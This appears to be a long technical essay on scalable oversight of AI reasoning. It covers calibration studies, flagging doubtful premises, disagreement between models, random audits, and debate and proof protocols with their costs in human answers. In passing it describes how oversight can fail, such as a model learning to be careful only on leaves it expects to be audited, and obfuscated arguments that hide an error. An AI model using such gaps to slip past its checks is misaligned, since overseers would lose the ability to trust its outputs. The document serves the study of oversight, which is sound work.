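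Later models vary widely. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, some of which nobody could answer without having been in a particular place on a particular day. It used the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the result, so lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% confidence would expect a score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. Five models did worse than the guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, and its stated confidence was nearly always either near 25% or above 80%.

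Models that state the same confidence can also differ in accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) had models read values off charts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated about 98% confidence on average, but GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 84%. Fable 5 was also right 97% of the time but stated only 89% confidence. The questions covered just 34 charts and tables, in three variants each, so the exact figures are rough, but they show why one threshold for flagging won't suit every model.

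Models are worse calibrated on harder questions. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects difficult questions from experts in many subjects. Scale Labs' public leaderboard for the exam reports each model's calibration error, which is roughly the typical gap in percentage points between its stated confidence and its accuracy. At the launch in early 2025, the errors were above 80 and accuracies were below 10%. By November 2026, the most accurate model was right 54.8% of the time, with an error of 39. The second most accurate was right 46.5% of the time, with an error of 20, so the most accurate model isn't necessarily the best at identifying which of its own premises are doubtful.

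Two features of the exam make models look more overconfident than they are. The organisers accepted only questions that had defeated several leading models of the time, so the early models' low accuracy was partly a result of how the questions were selected. Some of the reference answers are also wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely examined 99 of the physics questions and found that 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or not physical. A model that confidently gives the right answer to such a question gets marked as confidently wrong.

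### Good rankings with bad probabilities

To flag four of the sixteen leaves for people to check, the model only has to rank the doubtful ones above the safe ones, which doesn't require full calibration. Combining the answers requires better calibration, because the program multiplies the model's actual probabilities for every leaf that people don't check.

The probabilities a model states can be far from its actual success rate. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. The model then tried to settle them. The researchers excluded problems that were already solved or had no clear answer, which left 87. The model's average probability was 61.7%, but it solved nine problems,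 or 10.3%. Its Brier score would have been better if it had stated 50% for every problem.

But the ranking was still informative. A randomly chosen solved problem had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The model solved four of the 17 problems to which it gave at least 75%, and five of the other 70. These figures are uncertain because there were only nine successes, and the probabilities were about whether the model would find a proof, not whether a premise is true. If the same pattern holds for premises, a model's probabilities could help in choosing which ones to put to people, even when those probabilities shouldn't be multiplied together.

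One way to get a better signal is to avoid asking the model for a number. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models (3 to 9 billion parameters) state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. The spread of probability over the words a model might write next separates its right answers from its wrong ones much better than its stated confidence does, but developers who use a model through a company's interface often can't see those probabilities.

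Another option is to change what the model rates. In the five-step cycle, it rates premises that it wrote, and *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) suggests that it may be overconfident about them. In one of the paper's experiments, the model gives a separate confidence for each of four possible answers, including the wrong ones. Developers could do something similar by asking about both a leaf and its negation. If the model gives 90% to each, there is little reason to trust either number.

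People may also be better than the model at telling which questions it can answer. In *SciPredict* (2026), models predicted the outcomes of scientific experiments. The models' own ratings of confidence, difficulty and feasibility were a poor guide to their accuracy, but the models did better on questions that human experts had rated as more feasible. An expert could therefore mark the leaves that seem hard to predict. Marking leaves takes human time, but much less than answering them.

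### Looking for disagreement

A second way to flag a leaf is to collect several answers to it and send it to people if the answers differ. The answers can come from repeated runs of one model or from different models. Repeated runs catch mistakes that the model makes only some of the time. Different models can also catch a mistake that one of them makes every time, as long as the others don't share it.

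Suppose two models each get 5% of leaves wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.25% of leaves, and comparing their yes-or-no answers would catch nearly every mistake. If they learned the same mistakes from the same training data, both are wrong on the same 5% of leaves, and the comparison catches nothing. Real pairs of models fall between these two cases.

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) study what should happen once two models disagree. They used two pairs of models, GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking, and collected 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which exactly one model in a pair was right. They compared debate, in which each model had to defend its first answer, with a collaborative version. In the collaborative version, the models looked for the crux of their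 disagreement, the premise or step that divided them, and each could keep its answer or adopt the other's. Both versions ran for at most five turns with no human participants, and a weaker model then chose the final answer.

| How the final answer was chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge without help | 19.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 49.2% |
| Judge after two separate opinions | 57.0% |
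| Judge after a collaborative discussion | 62.1% |
| Stronger model of each pair, with no judge | 64.6% |

Collaboration beat debate in ten of the twelve combinations of models, judge and question set. The average gain was 21.3 points for the pair of GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2, but only 4.3 for GPT-4o and Claude. On average, though, the whole procedure did slightly worse than taking the stronger model's first answer. Doing that requires knowing which model is stronger on the subject, which developers could often find out from earlier questions.

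The judges contributed little. When the two models ended up agreeing, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. Collaboration's advantage over debate also depended on the judge being weak. With GPT-4o and Claude as the two models, collaboration beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges but trailed it by about three with stronger ones, so the results may not carry over to human experts.

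The most important result for flagging is that both pairs of models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, yet on average more than a third of the final answers were wrong. Jiang and colleagues call a shared wrong answer an "agreement trap". A system that sent only unresolved disagreements to people would have sent almost none of these questions, even though the models' initial disagreement on each one showed that at least one of them was wrong. It is safer to record each model's answer before the discussion and treat a leaf as doubtful if those answers differ. The discussion can still help by narrowing the question to the crux, which may be easier for a person to judge than the original leaf.

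The models' confidence during these discussions wouldn't have replaced the lost warning. They reported low, medium or high confidence, which the researchers converted to 25%, 50% and 75%. On this scale, squared error ranges from 0.06, for high confidence in a right answer, to 0.56, for high confidence in a wrong one. GLM-4.6 had errors of about 0.07 when it ended a turn with the right answer and 0.54 when it ended with the wrong one, which means it reported high confidence nearly every time, whether it was right or wrong.

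The study also can't show how often disagreement between the models fails to flag an error, because it excluded every question that both models initially got wrong.

### Paying an opponent to find the weak premise

The third way to flag leaves is to reward another model for finding mistakes. Bob has this role in debate, but here he only has to choose which leaf a person should see.

With some combination rules, Bob doesn't have to know much. In the example of the 99 published papers from Li and colleagues, suppose Alice names 66 that support her view, instead of 50. If her overall claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 are wrong. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one in four chance of exposing a false sub-claim.

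Li and colleagues extend this to other combination rules. They calculate the sensitivity of a split, ρ, which measures how easily a few wrong sub-claims could change the answer above them. The calculation also gives how often Bob should pick each sub-claim. If Alice's conclusion is false, he then has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false sub-claim. In the example with the papers, ρ is about 4. For the tutoring tree it is 16, since one false leaf is enough to make the finding false and a random pick has a one in sixteen chance of hitting it. The number of human answers needed grows with ρ, so for a tree like this Bob needs a better method than picking at random.

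A scoring rule can encourage Bob to name only the leaves he thinks could well be false. Suppose he gets four points if people answer "no" to the leaf he names and loses one point if they answer "yes". He then gains on average only if the leaf has more than a 20% chance of being false. If he shares the doubts in the first table, he will name the leaves about rehearsal and the size of the gain, break even on the one about the markers, and not name the rest. When human time is short, developers can raise the penalty so that he names fewer leaves.

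Bob's doubts are separate from Alice's, which is an advantage over asking Alice, the tree's author. He can still doubt a leaf she claims to be 99% sure of, and he can easily earn points from a confident false claim if he can spot it. In another version of debate, the opponent puts a probability on every sub-claim. But if Bob is a copy of Alice, he will believe most of what she believes, so it is better to use a different model with access to other evidence. Rewarding Bob also can't help with obfuscated arguments.

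None of the measurements above tests this arrangement. The debaters in the study by Jiang and colleagues had to defend fixed answers, so their low score is little evidence of how well an opponent would pick out weak premises.

### False premises that nobody flags

The worst case is a false premise to which the model assigns a high probability. Suppose the reading test in the tutoring study measures only speed, but the model assigns a 99% probability to the premise that it covers comprehension. People say "yes" to the four doubtful leaves, and the root's probability rises to 89%. The finding is unsound, but nothing in the finished tree shows the error.

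All three kinds of flag can miss a false premise when the model reports no doubt about it, repeated runs give the same answer, and an opponent with similar training accepts it too. Asking people about more of the doubtful leaves doesn't help, because the false premise isn't among them.

A random audit can show how common such premises are. A program samples at random, across many trees, from the leaves the model did not flag, and people judge them as they would any other leaf. The model must have no control over the selection, and it shouldn't be able to tell which leaves people will check. Otherwise, training could teach it to be careful only with those.

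Suppose people audit 100 unflagged leaves and find no mistakes. The table shows, for different true error rates, how likely this result is and how confident we could be in the root of the tutoring tree after four "yes" answers, assuming errors in its twelve unflagged leaves are independent.

| True error rate in unflagged leaves | Chance that 100 audits find nothing | Root after four "yes" answers |
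|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 99% |
| 1% | 37% | 89% |
| 2% | 13% | 78% |
| 3% | 5% | 69% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 54% |

A clean result is therefore good evidence against an error rate of 5% but weak evidence against 2%. With 95% confidence, 100 clean audits put the upper limit on the error rate at about 3%. At that rate, if errors are independent, nearly a third of trees like this one would contain a false premise that nobody flagged. If errors cluster, fewer trees are affected, but each of those contains several false premises.

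Developers need 299 audits that find no errors to show that the error rate is below 1%, the model's own estimate. They need about 700 to show with the same confidence that all twelve unflagged leaves are true in at least 95% of trees. Developers can spread these audits over thousands of trees because the audits measure the model's general error rate on unflagged leaves, which also means they can't establish that the leaves in any particular tree are true.

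The model's average error rate can also be low even if it is often wrong about one subject. Suppose one unflagged leaf in fifty is about how schools run their tests, and the model gets a fifth of those wrong and all the others right. 100 audits would find no mistakes about two times in three. Developers can reduce this risk by dividing the leaves by subject and auditing more leaves in the subjects where a mistake would do the most damage.

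If the audits find mistakes, developers can use the results to correct the model's probabilities. Three errors in 100 leaves suggest an error rate of about 3%, though anything from 0.6% to 8.5% is consistent with the data. The program can then use 97% in place of the 99% that the model stated. This keeps the model's ranking, which may be useful, but replaces its probabilities, which the studies above give little reason to trust. The audits have to start again after each round of training, because the changed model may make different mistakes.

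Audits count disagreements between the model and people, so they miss any mistake that both make, and they record an error when the model is right and the person is wrong. They also can't find a condition that the model left out of the tree, because they randomly sample only the leaves already there.

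## How many human answers a tree needs

Checking every leaf of a tree of width q and depth d takes q^d human answers, one per leaf. The tutoring tree needs 4² = 16, which is manageable. A tree with six levels and ten sub-claims under each claim has a million leaves. At ten minutes a leaf, checking them all would take one person more than 80 years of full-time work.

Flagging reduces the number of human answers by accepting the model's answers on leaves where it is confident. Another approach uses complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, to look for game rules that can expose a false conclusion when people judge only a few leaves. Good rules guarantee that a model honestly defending a true claim wins, and that a model defending a false claim loses with at least some known probability.

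*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the theorems define correctness by human judgement. They can guarantee that the root matches what people would have concluded by answering every leaf, but not that people would have answered correctly.

### What debaters with unlimited power could settle

Irving and colleagues analysed debate by replacing the human judge with a fast (polynomial-time) program, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, the program can answer the questions in the class P. If one debater can give it a solution to check, it can answer those in NP, which include many puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. If two debaters take turns for a polynomial number of rounds and play optimally, it can answer all the questions in PSPACE.

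PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the computation takes exponentially long. Examples include perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns, and counting the primes up to a number x. A computer needs little memory to count the primes, because it can go through the numbers one at a time and keep a running total, but the time needed grows exponentially with the number of digits in x.

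Debate can replace the long count with a short search for an error. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,499 primes up to a million, which is one too many. She must give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to her total, so at least one of them is wrong. Her opponent, Bob, picks a half with a wrong count, and Alice splits it again. After 20 rounds only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. If the upper limit has 300 digits instead, the debate takes about 1,000 rounds, which is still feasible for the judge.

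The debaters have a much harder job. Alice needs the exact count for every range Bob picks, and Bob needs to know which half is wrong. No computer could produce those counts for a 300-digit number, so the theorem assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power.

The result therefore concerns which questions a perfectly played debate could settle. Training might never find a winning strategy, even if one exists. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) calls it tempting to conclude that a human judge could supervise models that solve problems in PSPACE, but argues that research on supervising stronger models should centre on learning.

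### One human answer, if the model writes everything out

Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2023, limits the computing power an honest debater needs and counts human answers separately from the judge's other work. The task is a set of instructions that takes T steps to carry out, and some of the steps require human judgement.

One example is a review of the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The instructions are to find the studies, exclude any with clear flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks, and combine what remains. Whether a study has a clear flaw is a matter of judgement, so a long list of studies would normally require many human answers.

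*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the basic protocol in three steps:

1. Alice carries out the instructions and writes down every step, including what she predicts people would answer wherever the instructions call for judgement.
2. Bob points to one step that he thinks is wrong.
3. The verifier checks only that step, which takes at most one human answer.

If Alice's conclusion is wrong, at least one of her steps must be wrong, and Bob can find it by doing the work himself. If all her steps are right, nothing Bob points to will count against her. The number of human answers needed is the same whether the argument has ten steps or ten million. The honest debater's work exceeds the original task by at most a factor proportional to the logarithm of T, and the honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. With cross-examination, the verifier's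 running time also grows very slowly with T.

The protocol replaces nearly all human judgements with predictions. During training, Alice and Bob predict what people would answer, and only the verifier's question goes to a real person. The theorem assumes that these predictions are right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may overstate what the models can do.

This assumption is least plausible for key unknowns. In the tutoring tree, Bob would have to know how a well-informed person would answer all sixteen leaves, including whether tutors rehearsed the test questions. If the paper doesn't mention this, he can't find out by working harder, and he may then fail to object to the one leaf that is false.

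People also disagree, so the 2023 paper has a second version in which Alice predicts a probability. She might predict a 75% chance that a person would call a particular study clearly flawed. If Bob objects, the verifier asks many raters, and Alice wins if close to 75% of them say yes.

The number of human answers needed depends on K, which measures how far small changes in people's answers can move the final result. If no leaf's probability of getting a "yes" changes by more than one percentage point, the result changes by at most K points. The tutoring tree has sixteen leaves and a K of 16. If every leaf's probability of a "yes" falls from 100% to 99%, the root's falls to 85%, a change of 15 points. The number of human answers needed is proportional to K², so this tree needs 256 times as many as a task with a K of 1.

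Even when K is 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million answers on the disputed step, because the verifier has to detect differences as small as one part in 600. This number doesn't grow with the length of the argument. The paper's computer-checked proof uses different constants. A looser test would need far fewer answers. For example, estimating a 75% probability to within five points takes about 290, but the theorem doesn't cover a test that loose.

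The other problem is the length of what Alice writes. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* argues that any computation a model does could be rewritten as steps that people can judge, with only a polynomial increase in length. This follows from the common assumption in computer science that a simple idealised computer can simulate any other computation with only a polynomial slowdown. But a polynomial increase can still be too much. If the length is squared, a million steps become a trillion. A model may also have learned a shortcut from its training data, and fully justifying that shortcut could take an argument as long as the data.

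Alice can write less by expanding only the step that Bob disputes, but Bob then has to know which step is wrong before he sees any of the expansions. Suppose her argument has 1,000 steps that only a model can judge, each of which expands into 1,000 steps that a person can judge. Writing everything out takes a million steps. If Bob picks one of the first 1,000 and Alice expands only that one, she writes 2,000. In an obfuscated argument, neither debater knows which step is wrong, so Bob has to check all of them and the saving disappears.

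### Reading 23 bits of a debate about a million gates

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts bits, a smaller unit than a human answer. Its measure, debate query complexity, is the number of bits a verifier has to read to decide a debate correctly, including any it reads from the original question.

The task in their main protocol is a circuit, a network of gates that each turn two yes-or-no inputs into one output. One gate might output "yes" if both inputs are "yes", and another might output "yes" if either input is. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob then accepts her work or gives the number of a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The verifier reads this number, Alice's output for that gate, and the gate's two inputs.

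The gate's number takes log2(size) bits, where size is the number of gates, and the other three values take one bit each. The verifier therefore reads log2(size) + 3 bits, which rounds up to 23 for a million gates and 33 for a billion.

The total can't fall much further. Each bit the verifier reads can at most double the number of places it might look next, so a verifier that reads ℓ bits can reach fewer than 2^ℓ places. If the answer depends on all n bits of the question, the verifier must therefore read at least about log2(n) bits. Choosing at random where to look saves at most about three bits.

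Reading 23 bits is very different from making 23 human judgements. In the circuit, 20 of the bits are the address where the verifier should look, and a program can check the other three against the gate's rule, so no human judgement is involved. But to give a one-bit answer on whether the gain in reading is large enough to matter, a person might have to read several pages and think for an hour.

In the tutoring tree, four bits are enough to identify which of the sixteen leaves Bob disputes, but a person still has to judge that leaf. The theorem shows that finding the disputed point takes little work, even in an enormous argument, but it does not cover how much work it takes to judge it. The 2026 paper lists questions about human values as an open problem.

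The paper also assumes all-powerful debaters. Alice has to write a million outputs, and Bob has to know exactly where she went wrong.

### Choosing a sub-claim without knowing which is wrong

In the protocol by Li and colleagues, Bob doesn't need to know where the error is. He needs only the combination rule and Alice's answers. One run works as follows:

1. Alice answers the question at the root.
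2. She splits it into q sub-claims and answers each with yes or no. If the combination rule doesn't turn these answers into the one she gave above, she loses.
3. Bob calculates how sensitive her answer is to errors in the sub-claims. If the result is above a limit, ρ, that everyone knew in advance, she loses.
4. Otherwise Bob picks one sub-claim at random, using probabilities that come from the same calculation. Alice splits this sub-claim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat.
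5. After d levels, a person answers the leaf they have reached. Alice wins if the person agrees with her.

The measure of sensitivity is called fractional block sensitivity. A set of sub-claims is a sensitive block if reversing all of Alice's answers to them would change the answer to the claim above. Under "all must hold", if Alice says every sub-claim is true, any single sub-claim is a sensitive block. Under "most must hold", a block usually needs many sub-claims.

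The calculation is a linear program, which finds the largest or smallest value of a sum under simple limits. It gives each sensitive block B a weight w_B of zero or more and solves this problem:

- make the total of all the weights w_B as large as possible;
- for every sub-claim, keep the total weight of the blocks that contain it at 1 or less.

The largest possible total is the fractional block sensitivity. It measures how thinly Alice can spread her mistakes. Suppose the total is 4. Alice can divide each weight by 4 to get a probability for each block, pick one block using those probabilities, and answer every sub-claim in it wrongly. The answer above will always be wrong, but each sub-claim will have at most a one in four chance of being wrong.

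Bob's probabilities come from a second linear program, called the dual. It gives each sub-claim i a weight t_i of zero or more and solves the reverse problem:

- make the total of all the weights t_i as small as possible;
- for every sensitive block, keep the total weight of the sub-claims in it at 1 or more.

The two programs always have the same optimum. Bob picks each sub-claim with probability equal to its weight divided by the total weight. Since every sensitive block has weight at least 1, he picks a sub-claim from any given sensitive block with probability at least 1 divided by the sensitivity.

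In the example of the 99 published papers, if Alice's claim is false, at least 17 of the 66 that she names must be wrong. The best weights for Bob are 1/17 for each of those 66 papers and zero for the other 33, because Alice already concedes those 33. The weights add up to 66/17, or about 3.9, which Li and colleagues round to 4.

Bob's probabilities don't have to be equal. Suppose the claim requires a majority of the papers and one further premise, such as that the papers all measured the same thing. This premise is a sensitive block by itself, so its weight must be 1. The total weight rises to 83/17, or about 4.9. Bob picks the extra premise 20% of the time and each of the 66 papers 1.2% of the time.

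### Why a false root gets caught

Suppose Alice's answer at the root is false. If all her answers to the sub-claims were right, the combination rule would have given the right answer at the root, so at least one of them is wrong. Correcting all her wrong answers would change the result, so together they form a sensitive block. Bob therefore picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ.

If he does, Alice has to defend another false answer one level down, and the same reasoning applies. After d levels, the chance that she is still defending a false answer is at least ρ^-d. If she is, the person at the leaf disagrees with her and she loses. She can avoid this only by breaking a rule, in which case she loses immediately.

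With ρ at 4 and a depth of 3, one run catches a false root with a probability of at least 1/64. The debaters can repeat the protocol with new random choices, and 191 runs have at least a 95% chance of catching a false root. Each run ends in one human answer, so people answer at most 191 of the full tree's 970,299 leaves. With the exact value of ρ, 66/17, the number of runs falls to 174.

The saving depends heavily on Alice's margin. In the table, every split again has 99 sub-claims and a majority rule, and Alice claims that the same number of sub-claims are true each time.

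| Sub-claims Alice says are true | ρ | Human answers for 95% detection at depth 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1.98 | 22 |
| 80 | 2.58 | 50 |
| 66 | 3.88 | 174 |
| 55 | 9.17 | 2,306 |
| 50 | 50 | about 374,000 |

Under "all must hold", one wrong sub-claim is enough to reverse the answer, so each of the 99 needs a weight of 1 and ρ is 99. The chance of catching a false root in one run falls to 1 in 970,299, and 95% detection takes about 2.9 million runs. Checking every leaf once would take fewer checks and would be certain to catch the error. The tutoring tree has the same problem on a small scale, because 95% detection takes 47 runs but the tree has only 16 leaves.

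If Alice instead claims that a conclusion under "all must hold" is false, she needs to show only one failure. For the tutoring finding, she names one condition that fails and one leaf that makes it fail. Every sensitive block then includes the sub-claim she named, so ρ is 1 and one human answer is enough to check her claim. Checking a criticism of a long chain of reasoning therefore takes far fewer human answers than checking a defence of it.

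An honest Alice also never loses if a tree with low enough sensitivity exists and she can find it and answer every sub-claim in it correctly. Honesty is then her best strategy, whatever Bob does. Bob can catch a false claim by following the sampling rule, regardless of how Alice plays. The protocol covers the same problems as *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), but its guarantee holds for each question, not only on average.

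These conditions are hard to meet with a real model. Alice has to answer sub-claims at every level, including large ones near the root that nobody could judge directly. The human answers also have to be very reliable. In the example above, a dishonest Alice may lose only 1.6% of runs, and an honest Alice would lose nearly as often if people got 1% of leaves wrong.

### Why no cleverer protocol can do much better

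Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound for a checker that can see the whole tree and may ask m questions about the leaves. Some sensitive block at the root must receive at most a 1/ρ share of those questions. Each sub-claim in this block has its own sensitive block that receives at most a 1/ρ share of that sub-claim's questions, and so on down the tree. The leaves reached this way would reverse the root but receive at most a ρ^-d share of all the questions.

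If none of the questions hits this set, the checker gets the same answers whether the root is true or false. The chance of a hit is at most m × ρ^-d. For a checker to be right at least 95% of the time in both cases, m must therefore be at least 0.9 × ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and depth d = 3, this means at least 58 questions, so no protocol could reduce the 191 by much more than a factor of three.

The bound applies when every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and every leaf has a different question. It also assumes that human judgement is a black box, so the only way to learn an answer is to ask for it. Some famous results on proofs use the code of the computation inside the box, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could do this with human judgement.

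### Exchanging machine work for human answers

A lower bound of 58 questions is consistent with doubly-efficient debate needing only one human answer. The bound treats Bob and the judge as one checker and counts the questions of both. In doubly-efficient debate, Bob predicts people's answers to all the leaves, and each prediction counts as a question toward the bound. A real person answers only the leaf on which Bob and Alice disagree.

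The number of human answers can therefore fall to one if machine work rises to the order of q^d. The table compares the options for a tree of width 99 and depth 3. The third column counts the sub-claims that Alice must write and answer, including those above the leaves.

| Method | Human answers | Sub-claims Alice writes | What Bob has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every leaf | 970,299 | 980,199 | Nothing, as there is no Bob |
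| Doubly-efficient debate | 1 | 980,199 | How people would answer every leaf |
| Li and colleagues' protocol, majority rule, two thirds claimed true | 191 | at most 56,727 | The rule and Alice's answers |
| Li and colleagues' protocol, "all must hold" | about 2.9 million | at most 980,199 | The rule and Alice's answers |

For a tree of this size, a developer with plenty of computing power might well choose doubly-efficient debate if the models predict people's answers well. The choice is harder at depth 5, where the full tree has about 9.5 billion leaves and the sampling protocol with ρ at 4 needs about 3,070 human answers. Li and colleagues consider the machine work infeasible in most cases.

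Most real models would fall between these extremes. Bob won't know how people would answer every leaf, but he will usually have better information than the combination rule alone. If he suspects that several of the 66 papers are badly designed, he can choose those more often and may find an error sooner. But he then loses the guarantee, because a false paper that he trusts gets less than its share of the checks. To keep the guarantee, he could follow his suspicions in half the runs and the sampling rule in the other half, which would at most double the number of runs needed.

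### Proofs with one model and no opponent

Debate requires a second model that is about as capable as the first and has a reason to expose the first model's errors. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) asks when people could check a single model without an opponent. Earlier work had shown that this is impossible for some tasks that depend on a black box such as human judgement. If the result depends on every answer being right, the verifier has to check them all, as under "all must hold".

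Their main solution is for robust computations. A computation is ε-robust if its result stays the same when at most a fraction ε of the answers from the black box are wrong. The version that needs the fewest human answers uses tools from cryptography:

1. Alice carries out the whole computation and lists every question for people, with the answer she predicts.
2. She sends the verifier a short digital fingerprint of the list. If she changes an entry later, it will no longer match the fingerprint.
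3. She proves cryptographically that the computation gives her conclusion if the answers on the list are right. The verifier can check this proof without repeating the computation.
4. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, and Alice reveals them.
5. People answer these questions, and the verifier accepts the conclusion only if they agree with Alice every time.

If at most a fraction ε of the answers on the list are wrong, the conclusion is still right because the argument is robust. If more are wrong, the random sample has at most a 13.5% chance of missing all of them. For ε = 1%, this requires people to answer 200 questions, however long the list is. Raising the chance of catching at least one wrong answer to 95% requires 299.

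This is the same number as for the random audits of unflagged leaves, but here the sample can support a particular tree's conclusion, because a few undetected errors can't change that conclusion.

The tree of papers shows how this compares with Li and colleagues' protocol. Reversing the root takes at least 17 × 17 × 17 = 4,913 wrong leaves, or about 0.5% of the total. A 95% chance of detection takes about 590 human answers when sampling evenly from all the leaves, against 174 when Bob samples only where Alice's errors could matter. Li and colleagues describe the robustness condition, for a single split, as a special case of their own condition in which every answer has the same weight. Chen and colleagues also need the whole computation to be fixed at the start, while Li and colleagues let Alice write the tree as the debate goes on.

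Alice also has to do the full computation and predict every human answer, as in doubly-efficient debate. The guarantee holds only if she can't break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues give other versions whose guarantees hold against a model with unlimited computing power, but these take more rounds, and the number of human answers rises when later questions depend on earlier answers.

Chen and colleagues think it natural to assume robustness when the answers come from people, because people make mistakes and a conclusion that depends on a few of their answers isn't worth much. They suggest achieving robustness by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

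Repetition protects against scattered mistakes, but it doesn't reduce the number of checks an "all must hold" tree needs. Suppose 101 people answer each leaf of the tutoring tree, giving 1,616 answers. It takes 51 wrong answers to reverse one leaf, and with it the root, so the tree is robust to errors in about 3% of the answers. The protocol then needs about 65 random checks, whereas asking one person about each leaf would take 16. To need fewer checks, the argument must have several independent reasons for its conclusion, so that the conclusion still holds if one of them fails.

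Their second solution makes no assumption about the computation and needs only one question to the black box, but the black box must be a low-degree polynomial. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so comparing them at a random point will almost always reveal a difference. This test also works for low-degree polynomials over a large enough range of numbers. Alice commits to one polynomial for the questions and one for the answers, and the verifier compares her answer with the black box's at a single random point.

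This could work for a database, because a standard technique can convert one into such a polynomial. It is hard to see how it could work for people, because the random point will usually fall between the encoded questions, so there would be no English question for a person to answer.

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) proves that any debate with an efficient honest opponent can become an argument by a single model with the same guarantees. This suggests that removing the opponent matters less than who does the opponent's work and whether the opponent's questions to the oracle count as human answers.

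Few experiments have tested whether real tasks are robust enough. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) uses images of handwritten digits to test a related protocol in which the verifier can return the model to an earlier state. Each computation takes a majority over 256 partial views of an image. The researchers selected 50 images for which the result would stay the same even if an eighth of the answers were wrong.

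The paper calls this a proof of concept and notes that its verifier could have estimated each majority without help by sampling about as many views as the protocol uses. A harder test would use computations in which later questions depend on earlier answers. Many argument trees work this way, because a person's answer to one leaf can determine what the model should ask next.

All these protocols also assume that someone can state what would settle the question. Chen and colleagues' verifier has a full description of the computation and lacks only the time to carry it out. Chen and colleagues leave open whether similar proofs could work for tasks that people don't know how to do.

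## Getting and paying for the human answers

Counting human answers treats them all as equal in price, and mostly as correct. In practice, prices vary widely and some answers are wrong.

### What one answer costs

Before an expert can judge a leaf, staff have to find someone who knows the subject and write down the context the leaf needs, because the expert won't see the rest of the tree. The expert then reads this material and judges the leaf. If several experts answer the same leaf, someone also has to settle any disagreements.

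The budget below prices these steps for the tutoring tree, using assumed figures throughout. An expert costs $120 an hour and office staff cost $60. Finding an expert takes an hour of staff time, and one expert can answer all the leaves under a given condition. Staff take 15 minutes to write up each leaf, and an expert takes ten minutes to read it and ten to judge it. When three experts answer each leaf, they disagree on one leaf in four, and settling each disagreement takes another half-hour of expert time.

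| | One expert per leaf, all 16 leaves | Three experts per leaf, all 16 leaves | Three experts per leaf, 4 doubtful leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding experts | $240 | $720 | $360 |
| Writing the context | $240 | $240 | $60 |
| Reading the context | $320 | $960 | $240 |
| Judging | $320 | $960 | $240 |
| Settling disagreements | none | $240 | $60 |
| Total | $1,120 | $3,120 | $960 |

Asking three experts about the four doubtful leaves costs less than asking one expert about all sixteen. Judging makes up only 29% of the cost in the first column. Keeping a standing panel of experts would remove the cost of finding them, which would save more money than halving the time each judgement takes.

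The budget assumes that experts can answer from the written material. If someone has to phone schools for an hour to find out whether tutors rehearsed the test questions, that leaf costs at least $60 more.

Some of the money also goes on questions that turn out to be unusable. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collects long solutions to hard problems in which experts marked the errors, and describes such labels as expensive and slow to produce. Experts judged only 222 of the 319 medical samples, and 120 of the 192 samples in Lojban, an invented language, to be unambiguous and ready to use. If leaves failed at the same rate as the medical samples, each usable answer would cost 1.4 times as much.

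A bare "yes" or "no" is cheaper than an answer with a reason, but it can hide a mistake in the reasoning. Some of the arguments that Recchia and colleagues collected are right that a computer program is faulty but wrong about what the fault is. An expert who rejects a leaf for a bad reason teaches the model badly, so a sentence of explanation may be worth the extra minute.

The price also depends on who answers. A statistician might check the tutoring paper's margin of error in five minutes, while a reading teacher might need an afternoon. *Active Domain Knowledge Acquisition with 100-Dollar Budget* (2025) therefore gives each question-expert pair its own cost and aims to choose the pairs that most improve the trained model within a fixed budget.

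### How mistakes spread through a tree

If people get 5% of leaves wrong, a set of twenty answers has a 64% chance of containing at least one mistake. Taking the majority answer from several people for each leaf lowers that chance quickly as more people are asked, as long as their mistakes are independent.

| People per leaf | Majority wrong on one leaf | At least one mistake in 20 leaves | Sound tutoring finding rejected |
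|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 64% | 56% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 14% | 11% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 2% | 2% |

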